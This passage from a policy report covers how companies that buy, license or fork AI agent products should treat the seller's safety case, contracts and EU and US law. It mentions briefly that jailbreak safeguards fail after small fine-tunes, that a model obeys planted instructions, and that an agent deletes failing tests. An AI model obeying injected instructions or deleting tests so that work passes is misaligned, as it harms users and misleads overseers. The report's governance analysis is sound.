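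The more moderate position is that the recipient can reuse the originator's evidence but not its conclusion. The 149 clean attempts are still evidence about the build that the originator tested, but the recipient has to work out which results its own changes affect, repeat those tests and write a new conclusion. *Regulating AI Agents* mostly supports this. Agent builders depend on assurances from the model's provider, but the provider can't foresee every scaffold, set of tools and environment, so nobody can finish managing the risks before the model reaches a product. *Physical AI* (2026) makes the related point that replacing a robot's model and raising its permitted speed can affect different parts of its safety argument.

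In 2024 Cârlan and colleagues proposed *dynamic safety cases*, which developers revise with the help of software as the system and its risks change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a tool that updates the case after each round of design or testing, a validator that outside reviewers use to check it, and a registry that preserves the approved versions. A recipient with access to such a registry could see which claims the originator had weakened over the years.

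This position requires somebody to know what each piece of evidence depends on, and originators seldom write that down. Changes can also interact. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that merging several adapters may erase the safety assumptions under which developers evaluated each one. Deskhand's makers merged two whole models, so separate tests of Fernleaf and Fernleaf-Shell would be poor evidence about the merged model. Software can detect a fall in a test score, but it won't detect that the engineer who read the logs has left unless somebody included that job in the case. The practical answer is to repeat any test whose conditions are unclear, so poor records mean more testing but don't make the method unworkable.

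The strictest position is that the recipient should start the safety case again. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies groups of AI agents, comes close to this. It recommends rerunning its whole procedure, rather than carrying over earlier numbers, in each new deployment and after any change to the model, the prompt, the resources or the rules. The argument for starting again is most convincing when the seller chose which evidence to show, or when nobody can tell which build was tested.

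Someone who has rebuilt a system's safety case will probably also understand it better than someone who received a finished one. Barrett and colleagues want the person who approves a system to be able to explain its safety case, challenge it and predict how a change would affect it.

But starting again is slow. Retesting Deskhand fully at the 2% level would take 16,092 runs, which is only part of the work, and existing customers would keep using the old version in the meantime. Taken literally, the position also wastes the most useful part of the record, which is the list of failures. An attack that worked for the originator is worth trying on every later version, while a test that the originator's build passed is worth much less once the model or the prompt has changed. Even a recipient who distrusts the whole safety case should therefore keep that list.

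In most deals, the recipient should keep every failing result from the inherited safety case, treat a passing result as out of date once something it depends on has changed, and write the conclusion itself. It should start again if the model has been replaced or if nobody can match the evidence to a particular build. Accepting the whole case makes sense only if nothing but the owner has changed, and then only until a set date.

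### Where the comparison with industry fails

The biggest difference is that a new oil or nuclear operator needs a regulator's permission, and the old operator stays responsible until the regulator agrees. The buyer of an agent product normally decides for itself whether the safety case still holds, although some AI laws add duties. A buyer that wants a similar check has to create one, for example by giving an outside reviewer the power to delay a release.

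Reactors are also far better understood than language models. The regulator's structural specialist assessing Hunterston B could rely on a prediction that corrosion would remove 0.24 millimetres of metal from each exposed surface, in a justification covering 20 years. Nobody can make a comparable prediction about how a model will respond to next year's attacks, and attackers, unlike corrosion, change their methods when an attempt fails. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in 2024 that frontier AI lacked the established theory and practice of older industries, and that it didn't expect its early sketches of safety cases to give high confidence.

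The offshore and nuclear rules are of little help with licensed or forked agents, because a power station has only one operator at a time. Licensing or forking an agent creates a second product while the original remains in use, so both companies need up-to-date safety cases, and each will discover flaws that affect the other's product.

AI agent products also change faster than offshore installations. The normal minimum notice for transferring an offshore installation is three months, which is roughly how long OpenAI gave Cursor to replace its models. A recipient that needed three months to approve each model change might never catch up.

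The hospital software company can attack its copy of Deskhand 149 times overnight and then delete it, which nobody could do with a rocket. A recipient that can repeat the test this easily has less excuse for relying on old evidence.

AI companies also should not assume that the industrial method is proven. Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases but acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, while critics argue that they can give false assurance because they are so hard to write or review well.

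### When the originator has no safety case

Probably few agent products have a safety case, though it is hard to tell because a company can write one and keep it private. DeepMind's published case covered Google's internal use of its models, not a product for sale, and even Buhl and colleagues' definition of frontier developers excludes companies that build products on other people's models. A recipient should ask for a safety case but expect to be offered something else, often the *system card* for the underlying model.

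A system card is a report in which a developer describes a new model and the tests it ran on it. Buhl and colleagues note that system cards arguably already make "inability" arguments, meaning that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. That makes them a partial substitute:

| Part of a safety case | What a system card may supply | What Deskhand's recipient has to add |
|---|---|---|
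| Objectives | The developer's limits for catastrophic harm | Limits for ordinary harm, such as stolen tokens |
| Arguments | Why the model lacks certain dangerous abilities | Why the scaffold, settings and staff keep the risk low |
| Evidence | Test results for one version of the model | Results for the finished agent, including the known attacks |
| Scope | The model version and how the developer offers it | The recipient's tools, permissions, customers and end date |

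A card for Fernleaf wouldn't cover Deskhand's fetch tool or who reads the logs. It might not even describe Deskhand's model well after fine-tuning, merging and compression. If the product runs on a hosted model, the card may be the best evidence available about the model, but the recipient has to check that it covers the version in use and replace the card when the supplier changes versions.

The hospital software company can write its own short safety case, with its scan, lineage record and test results supplying most of the evidence. It still needs to choose an objective, explain why the evidence is enough, and list what would invalidate the conclusion. For a low-risk agent, this might take three or four pages. Somebody who doesn't benefit from an early release should try to find a false assumption in it, and then one person should sign it.

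## Who answers for an inherited flaw under contract and law

If the person who signs Deskhand's safety case is wrong and an inherited flaw harms customers, the contract between the originator and the recipient can settle which of them bears the cost. But it usually can't keep the recipient from being sued by a customer or fined by a regulator.

### Buying the company

A buyer paying $40 million for all the shares in Deskhand's maker would want a *warranty*, a statement of fact in the contract, such as "the product has no unfixed security flaws". If the statement is false, the buyer can claim compensation from the sellers. Sellers usually try to limit the warranty to flaws they know about. That wording could free them from liability for any flaw described in an unopened report in Deskhand's mailbox, so the contract should define "know" to include anything in the mailbox.

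The sellers then attach a *disclosure schedule*, a list of exceptions to the warranties. If the schedule mentions that customers' tokens never expire, the buyer normally can't claim under the warranty when a thief uses one. Thorough disclosure therefore helps the buyer repair the product but weakens the buyer's legal claim. For flaws on the schedule, the buyer can negotiate a lower price or ask for an *indemnity*, a promise to cover a particular loss whether or not anyone broke a warranty.

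Courts differ on whether a buyer can still claim on a warranty after closing if it knew from its own tests that the warranty was false, so the contract should settle the point. Insurance against broken warranties doesn't help much with such flaws, since insurers normally exclude anything the buyer's team already knew.

The sellers may be unable to pay a claim once they have spent the money, so the buyer can hold back part of the price, often in *escrow*, an account that a third party controls. Suppose $4 million stays there for 18 months. If the buyer discovers a token theft in month 12 and loses $7 million, the account covers $4 million. If the contract also caps claims at that amount, the buyer bears the other $3 million. If the buyer discovers the theft in month 20, the sellers already have the money and the deadline for claims may have passed. The Drift thefts came almost 18 months after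 the purchase of Drift.

### Buying assets, licensing and forking

After a share purchase, Deskhand's maker keeps its liabilities. The buyer has to claim against the former shareholders, because Deskhand's maker is now the buyer's subsidiary.

An asset purchase lets the buyer take the code and leave past claims with the seller. US courts make exceptions, for example when the buyer is really the same business under a new name. The protection covers only past claims, so new customers can hold the buyer responsible if it ships them the flawed fetch tool. The seller may also have paid out the proceeds and closed down, leaving nobody to honour its warranties.

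A licensee has a continuing relationship with the originator, so it can ask for fixes as well as new vulnerability reports and compensation. The originator's duty to provide these should survive its sale, since Windsurf was sold days after Google's deal. The originator may still have no engineers left to write fixes, and a licensee can prepare for that by obtaining the full source code and the right to change it. Software licences commonly cap compensation at about a year's fees, which could be far less than a breach costs.

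Licensors also need information from their customers. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, recommends that a model's licensor require customers to report fine-tuning, allow audits, supply documentation and cover fines that their breaches cause. These terms all protect the licensor, but a licensee with enough bargaining power could ask for prompt notice of changes to the model, the right to inspect test results, and reimbursement for fines resulting from flaws the licensor concealed.

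Someone who forks an open-source agent gets none of this. Apache 2.0, the licence that Roo Code used, provides the code "as is" and excludes most liability for damage. It lets a fork's developers offer their own customers a warranty, but they must then protect the original contributors against any resulting liability. A company that sells a fork with a security guarantee therefore takes on the whole risk of code it didn't write. The "as is" clause also doesn't release the company from its own legal duties to customers or regulators.

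### Marriott and Starwood

In July 2014 an attacker broke into the network of the hotel group Starwood. Marriott bought Starwood in September 2016 without discovering the intrusion and kept running its reservation system while preparing to replace it. A monitoring tool raised an alarm in September 2018. The breach affected an estimated 339 million guest records.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, announced in July 2019 that it intended to fine Marriott £99.2 million. It said that Marriott had not done enough due diligence when it bought Starwood and should also have done more to secure its systems. The fine was only a proposal, and Marriott still had the right to respond, so the announcement did not establish that a buyer is liable for poor checks before a deal.

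In its final decision, in October 2020, the ICO fined Marriott £18.4 million but made no finding against its checks before the purchase. The ICO accepted that a buyer may be unable to examine a competitor's systems in depth during a takeover, but said the need for due diligence continues after the deal closes. It penalised Marriott for how it ran the acquired systems from 25 May 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, about 20 months after the purchase. The ICO found that Marriott had not adequately monitored powerful accounts and databases or controlled what software could run on critical servers, and had left some data unencrypted, including passport numbers.

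The final decision is the better guide for someone buying an agent product. A buyer that skips the checks before signing has not necessarily broken the law, but it has to secure what it runs afterwards, and arguing that the attacker was there first is a weak defence after 20 months. The decision doesn't establish how long a buyer has. A company that acquires Deskhand and discovers the permanent tokens in its first week should probably assume it has weeks rather than years to cancel them, because cancelling a token takes less time than rebuilding a hotel reservation system.

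Contract terms would have given Marriott little protection. Starwood was a listed company, and the buyer of a listed company rarely gets warranties that last beyond closing, because the sellers are thousands of shareholders who have already been paid. Even a typical escrow would have expired before September 2018. In the US, Marriott agreed in 2024 to pay $52 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia over this and other breaches.

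### When a recipient becomes the provider under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most duties for an AI system on its *provider*, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. The heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as those for screening job applicants, marking exams or running critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 25* sets out three ways in which another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

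- It puts its own name or trademark on one that is already on the market. The two companies can agree to divide the duties differently.
- It makes a *substantial modification* to one, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose the provider assessed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, proposes guidance on which changes might qualify. The candidates include fine-tuning, new tools, agent scaffolding, revised system prompts, weaker filters and new arrangements for human oversight. These cover most of what a recipient does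 to an agent in its first year. CERRE wants the definition to exclude routine updates. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that includes the paper.

Suppose the hospital software company sells Deskhand under its own name as a coding assistant. Deskhand isn't high-risk, so rebranding it doesn't trigger Article 25. If the company adapts it to rank applicants for hospital jobs, the system becomes high-risk and the company becomes its provider. The company then needs a conformity assessment for the whole system, including the parts it inherited.

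The first company stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. A July 2026 amendment specifies that this help must include enough technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes". This gives the new provider something close to a legal right to the record of known flaws. But the original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Deskhand's makers could do that with one sentence in the licence. CERRE notes that an original provider that does this might still owe some help under a separate rule on suppliers, and that the Act doesn't appear to require the new provider to tell the original one about a modification.

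The same amendment delayed these rules. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a recipient that needs the originator's list of failure modes has to get it by contract.

These rules fit agents badly. A recruitment tool has one purpose, which its provider can assess in advance, but a general agent with access to a company's files might start comparing job applicants because a manager asked it to tidy a folder. CERRE argues that the rule on changing a system's purpose doesn't suit this case, because nobody decided to deploy the agent for recruitment. It also points out that a general-purpose system usually has no original conformity assessment to compare a change with.

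### The one-third rule for modified models

The AI Act has separate duties for providers of *general-purpose* models, which can do many kinds of task. These duties, which began in August 2025, include documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider.

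The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. The Commission treats a modification as an indication of such a change if it used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Developers measure this computing power in operations, the individual calculations a computer performs.

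Suppose Fernleaf took 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and the hospital software company fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10^22:

```
threshold:   3 x 10^24 / 3           = 1 x 10^24 operations
fine-tune:   3 x 10^22 / (3 x 10^24) = 1% of the original training
```

The company would need about 33 times as much fine-tuning to reach the threshold. Yet 1% is enough to change how a model behaves. In an experiment described earlier, fine-tuning on 100 carefully chosen harmless examples made most jailbreaks work. The Commission's threshold measures how much work someone did on a model, which is a poor guide to whether the safeguards still work.

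Cursor said the base model accounted for only a quarter of the total computing power used to train Composer 2. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing power as the original model's, or nine times the threshold. Cursor would then probably count as the provider of a new model in the EU, although its duties would cover only its modification.

A missing lineage record lowers the threshold. According to Freshfields, a company that doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it should use a third of 10^23 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10^25 for one with systemic risk. Without a figure for Fernleaf, the hospital software company's threshold would fall from 1 × 10^24 to about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, and the same fine-tune would reach 90% of it.

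Below the threshold, it isn't clear who answers for the modified model. In Orrick's reading of the rules, the original provider remains responsible unless the licensee markets the model under its own name, even though the provider may not know about the change. It is also unclear from the guidelines whether several small fine-tunes count together toward the threshold, so a recipient that retrains every month should keep a running total.

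According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the threshold is deliberately high so that most fine-tuning doesn't trigger a provider's duties. Without a threshold, every company that adapts an open model would have to document it as a developer does, which would burden thousands of harmless projects.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

For a product like Deskhand, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act matters more than the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, with no threshold for computing power. A company that sells a product under its own name is the *manufacturer*, even if someone else wrote the code. A company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it is also a manufacturer, at least for the part it changed. CERRE notes that the Cyber Resilience Act's definition of a substantial modification closely follows the AI Act's.

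The Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also apply to products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. A company that took over Deskhand last year can't wait until its next version to set up this process, and it will struggle to meet the 24-hour deadline if nobody reads the mailbox where reports arrive.

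The remaining duties start on 11 December 2027:

| Duty | What it means for a recipient |
|---|---|
| Take care when choosing third-party components, including open-source ones | Check the bundled browser engine and the upstream editor before shipping them |
| Supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities | An inherited "won't fix" list becomes evidence against the recipient |
| Report a flaw in a component to whoever maintains it, and share any fix | Tell upstream about the flaw as well as patching the fork |
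| Handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years | Budget for merges and security staff, not only for the purchase |

Products on sale before that date are exempt from these duties unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A recipient that rebuilds an old agent around a new model may lose that exemption.

Under the Act, a fork's manufacturer has to report a flaw to the original project, but the original project has no general duty to find its forks and warn them. Manufacturers must publish information about flaws they have fixed, so a fork's maintainers can read it. Volunteers who publish an agent without any commercial activity don't have a manufacturer's duties, but a company that forks their project and charges for it does.

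The Act generally doesn't cover a service that runs only on the supplier's servers, unless the service is part of a product such as a desktop app. It also concerns cybersecurity, so it doesn't cover every flaw in an agent. A model's tendency to obey planted instructions seems to fit the definition of a vulnerability because an attacker can exploit it, but careless deletion of failing tests probably doesn't.

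New EU rules on product liability also cover software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An individual who suffers harm such as injury or property damage can claim against a company that substantially modified the product. But the company has a defence if the defect was in a part its modification didn't affect. This could protect a recipient that changed Deskhand's interface and left the faulty fetch tool alone. The defence is less useful to a company that sells the product under its own name, because the rules treat it as a manufacturer too.

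### New York drops its transfer rule

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2025, covered transfers of frontier models directly. If a developer sold its full intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the buyer became the model's "large developer" and took on the duties of that role. A licence would not have met this condition, and a seller that kept even limited research rights might have remained responsible.

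New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the whole text and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The transfer clause is no longer in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. A9449, the Assembly's text of the act, defines a *frontier developer* as a person who trained a frontier model or started training one, using more than 10^26 operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) concludes that the act does not cover companies that only use, license, host or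 build on other developers' models.

A large frontier developer needs a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and must renew it whenever ownership of the model changes. The statement includes the developer's names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, but not known flaws, failed tests or the state of the safeguards. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

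It is unclear under A9449 who must file after a sale. The duty falls on a large frontier developer, and a buyer that trained nothing doesn't meet that definition. Yet the penalty applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term A9449 doesn't define, without the required filing. The new oversight office could clarify this through its power to write rules. Until it does, filing would be sensible for a buyer of frontier weights, since the form is short.

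### Whether California's law reaches a buyer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same definitions, which the California Department of Technology reproduces in *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* shows that SB 53 has no equivalent of New York's ownership filing. Whether SB 53 applies after a sale therefore depends heavily on how the parties arrange the deal.

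Suppose a startup with $50 million in revenue trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, and a retailer with $3 billion in revenue wants the model. If the retailer buys the startup's shares, the startup is still the company that trained the model. The retailer becomes its affiliate, and their combined revenue makes the startup a large frontier developer. It then has to publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

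If the retailer buys only the weights, it has trained nothing and probably isn't a frontier developer. The startup still is, because it trained the model, but it may no longer have the weights or any way of knowing what the model does. A developer must report serious incidents involving "its frontier models", and the startup could argue that this model is no longer its own. If that argument succeeded, nobody would have to report an incident.

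Fine-tuning probably wouldn't change the answer. If the retailer used 10^24 operations to fine-tune the model, the result would still be a frontier model, because the total includes the original training. But the definition of a developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used", and the retailer has used 1% of the required amount. A regulator could argue that the original training counts towards the retailer's total too. The wording makes that harder to argue, though a court might be more receptive if the retailer had obviously split up the deal to avoid the law. The retailer would also find it harder to avoid the law after a full merger, in which the startup ceases to exist and the retailer takes over its obligations.

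California has a regular chance to fix this, because its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can check. A clause like New York's old one would meet both criteria reasonably well, since a contract of sale has a date and names the new owner.

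Even a perfect transfer clause would not help with most agent products, because both laws concern catastrophic risks, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage from one incident. A theft of customer tokens would almost never qualify.

### Agents below the thresholds

For the hospital software company, which licenses Deskhand and sells it as a coding assistant, the position is roughly this:

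| Law | Does it apply? | Does it require anyone to hand over known flaws? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | No, unless the purpose changes | Yes, once the rules apply, but the originator can opt out |
| AI Act, modified models | Not with a 1% fine-tune | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, for a desktop product sold in the EU | Not privately to a licensee or fork |
| RAISE Act and SB 53 | No; it trained no frontier model | No |
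| Data protection law | Yes, if the agent handles personal data | No, but the company must secure what it runs |

The company can therefore be responsible for a flaw under two of these laws, but none of them gives it the right to see the originator's report about that flaw. A large buyer can put that right in its contract. A small licensee often has to accept standard terms, and someone who forks the code has no contract to negotiate.

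The best argument for a new duty to pass on flaw reports is that the originator already has them and can share them with little effort, while the recipient may spend months finding the same flaws again. Computing power is also a poor measure of the danger. Deskhand's 14-billion-parameter model took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train, but it can run commands and use customers' tokens. EU legislators already have suitable wording in Article 25, and could extend "known limitations and failure modes" to any commercial agent that holds customers' credentials.

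Imposing legal duties for inherited flaws carries risks. Each transfer of a list of unfixed flaws creates another copy that somebody could leak. An originator that must disclose every known flaw may search less for them. Volunteer maintainers might stop publishing their code if each fork created legal work for them. CERRE warns that broad rules on modification could discourage companies from improving their systems, which would leave old flaws in place for longer.

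Disclosure alone wouldn't be enough either. Google launched Antigravity with data-leak flaws that had already been publicly reported, so a duty to hand over the reports would have changed nothing unless Google also had to decide what to do about each one.

A narrow rule would avoid most of these problems. It would require a company that sells or licenses an agent holding customers' credentials to give the recipient its open and rejected vulnerability reports in confidence. The recipient would have to record a decision on each report before its own first release. Volunteers would be exempt, and neither side would file anything unless a regulator asked. The rule would add little work for companies that already follow the steps in the earlier sections, and it would give small licensees reports they can't get by negotiating.

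Safeguards that disappear during a small fine-tune are harder to regulate. A lower computing threshold would cover thousands of harmless changes and still miss the 100-example case. Legislators could instead require companies to run the same safety tests before and after fine-tuning, and to tell customers if the results get much worse. This would measure the loss of safeguards directly, but no agreed set of tests exists, and a company that chose its own could pick ones it expected to pass.
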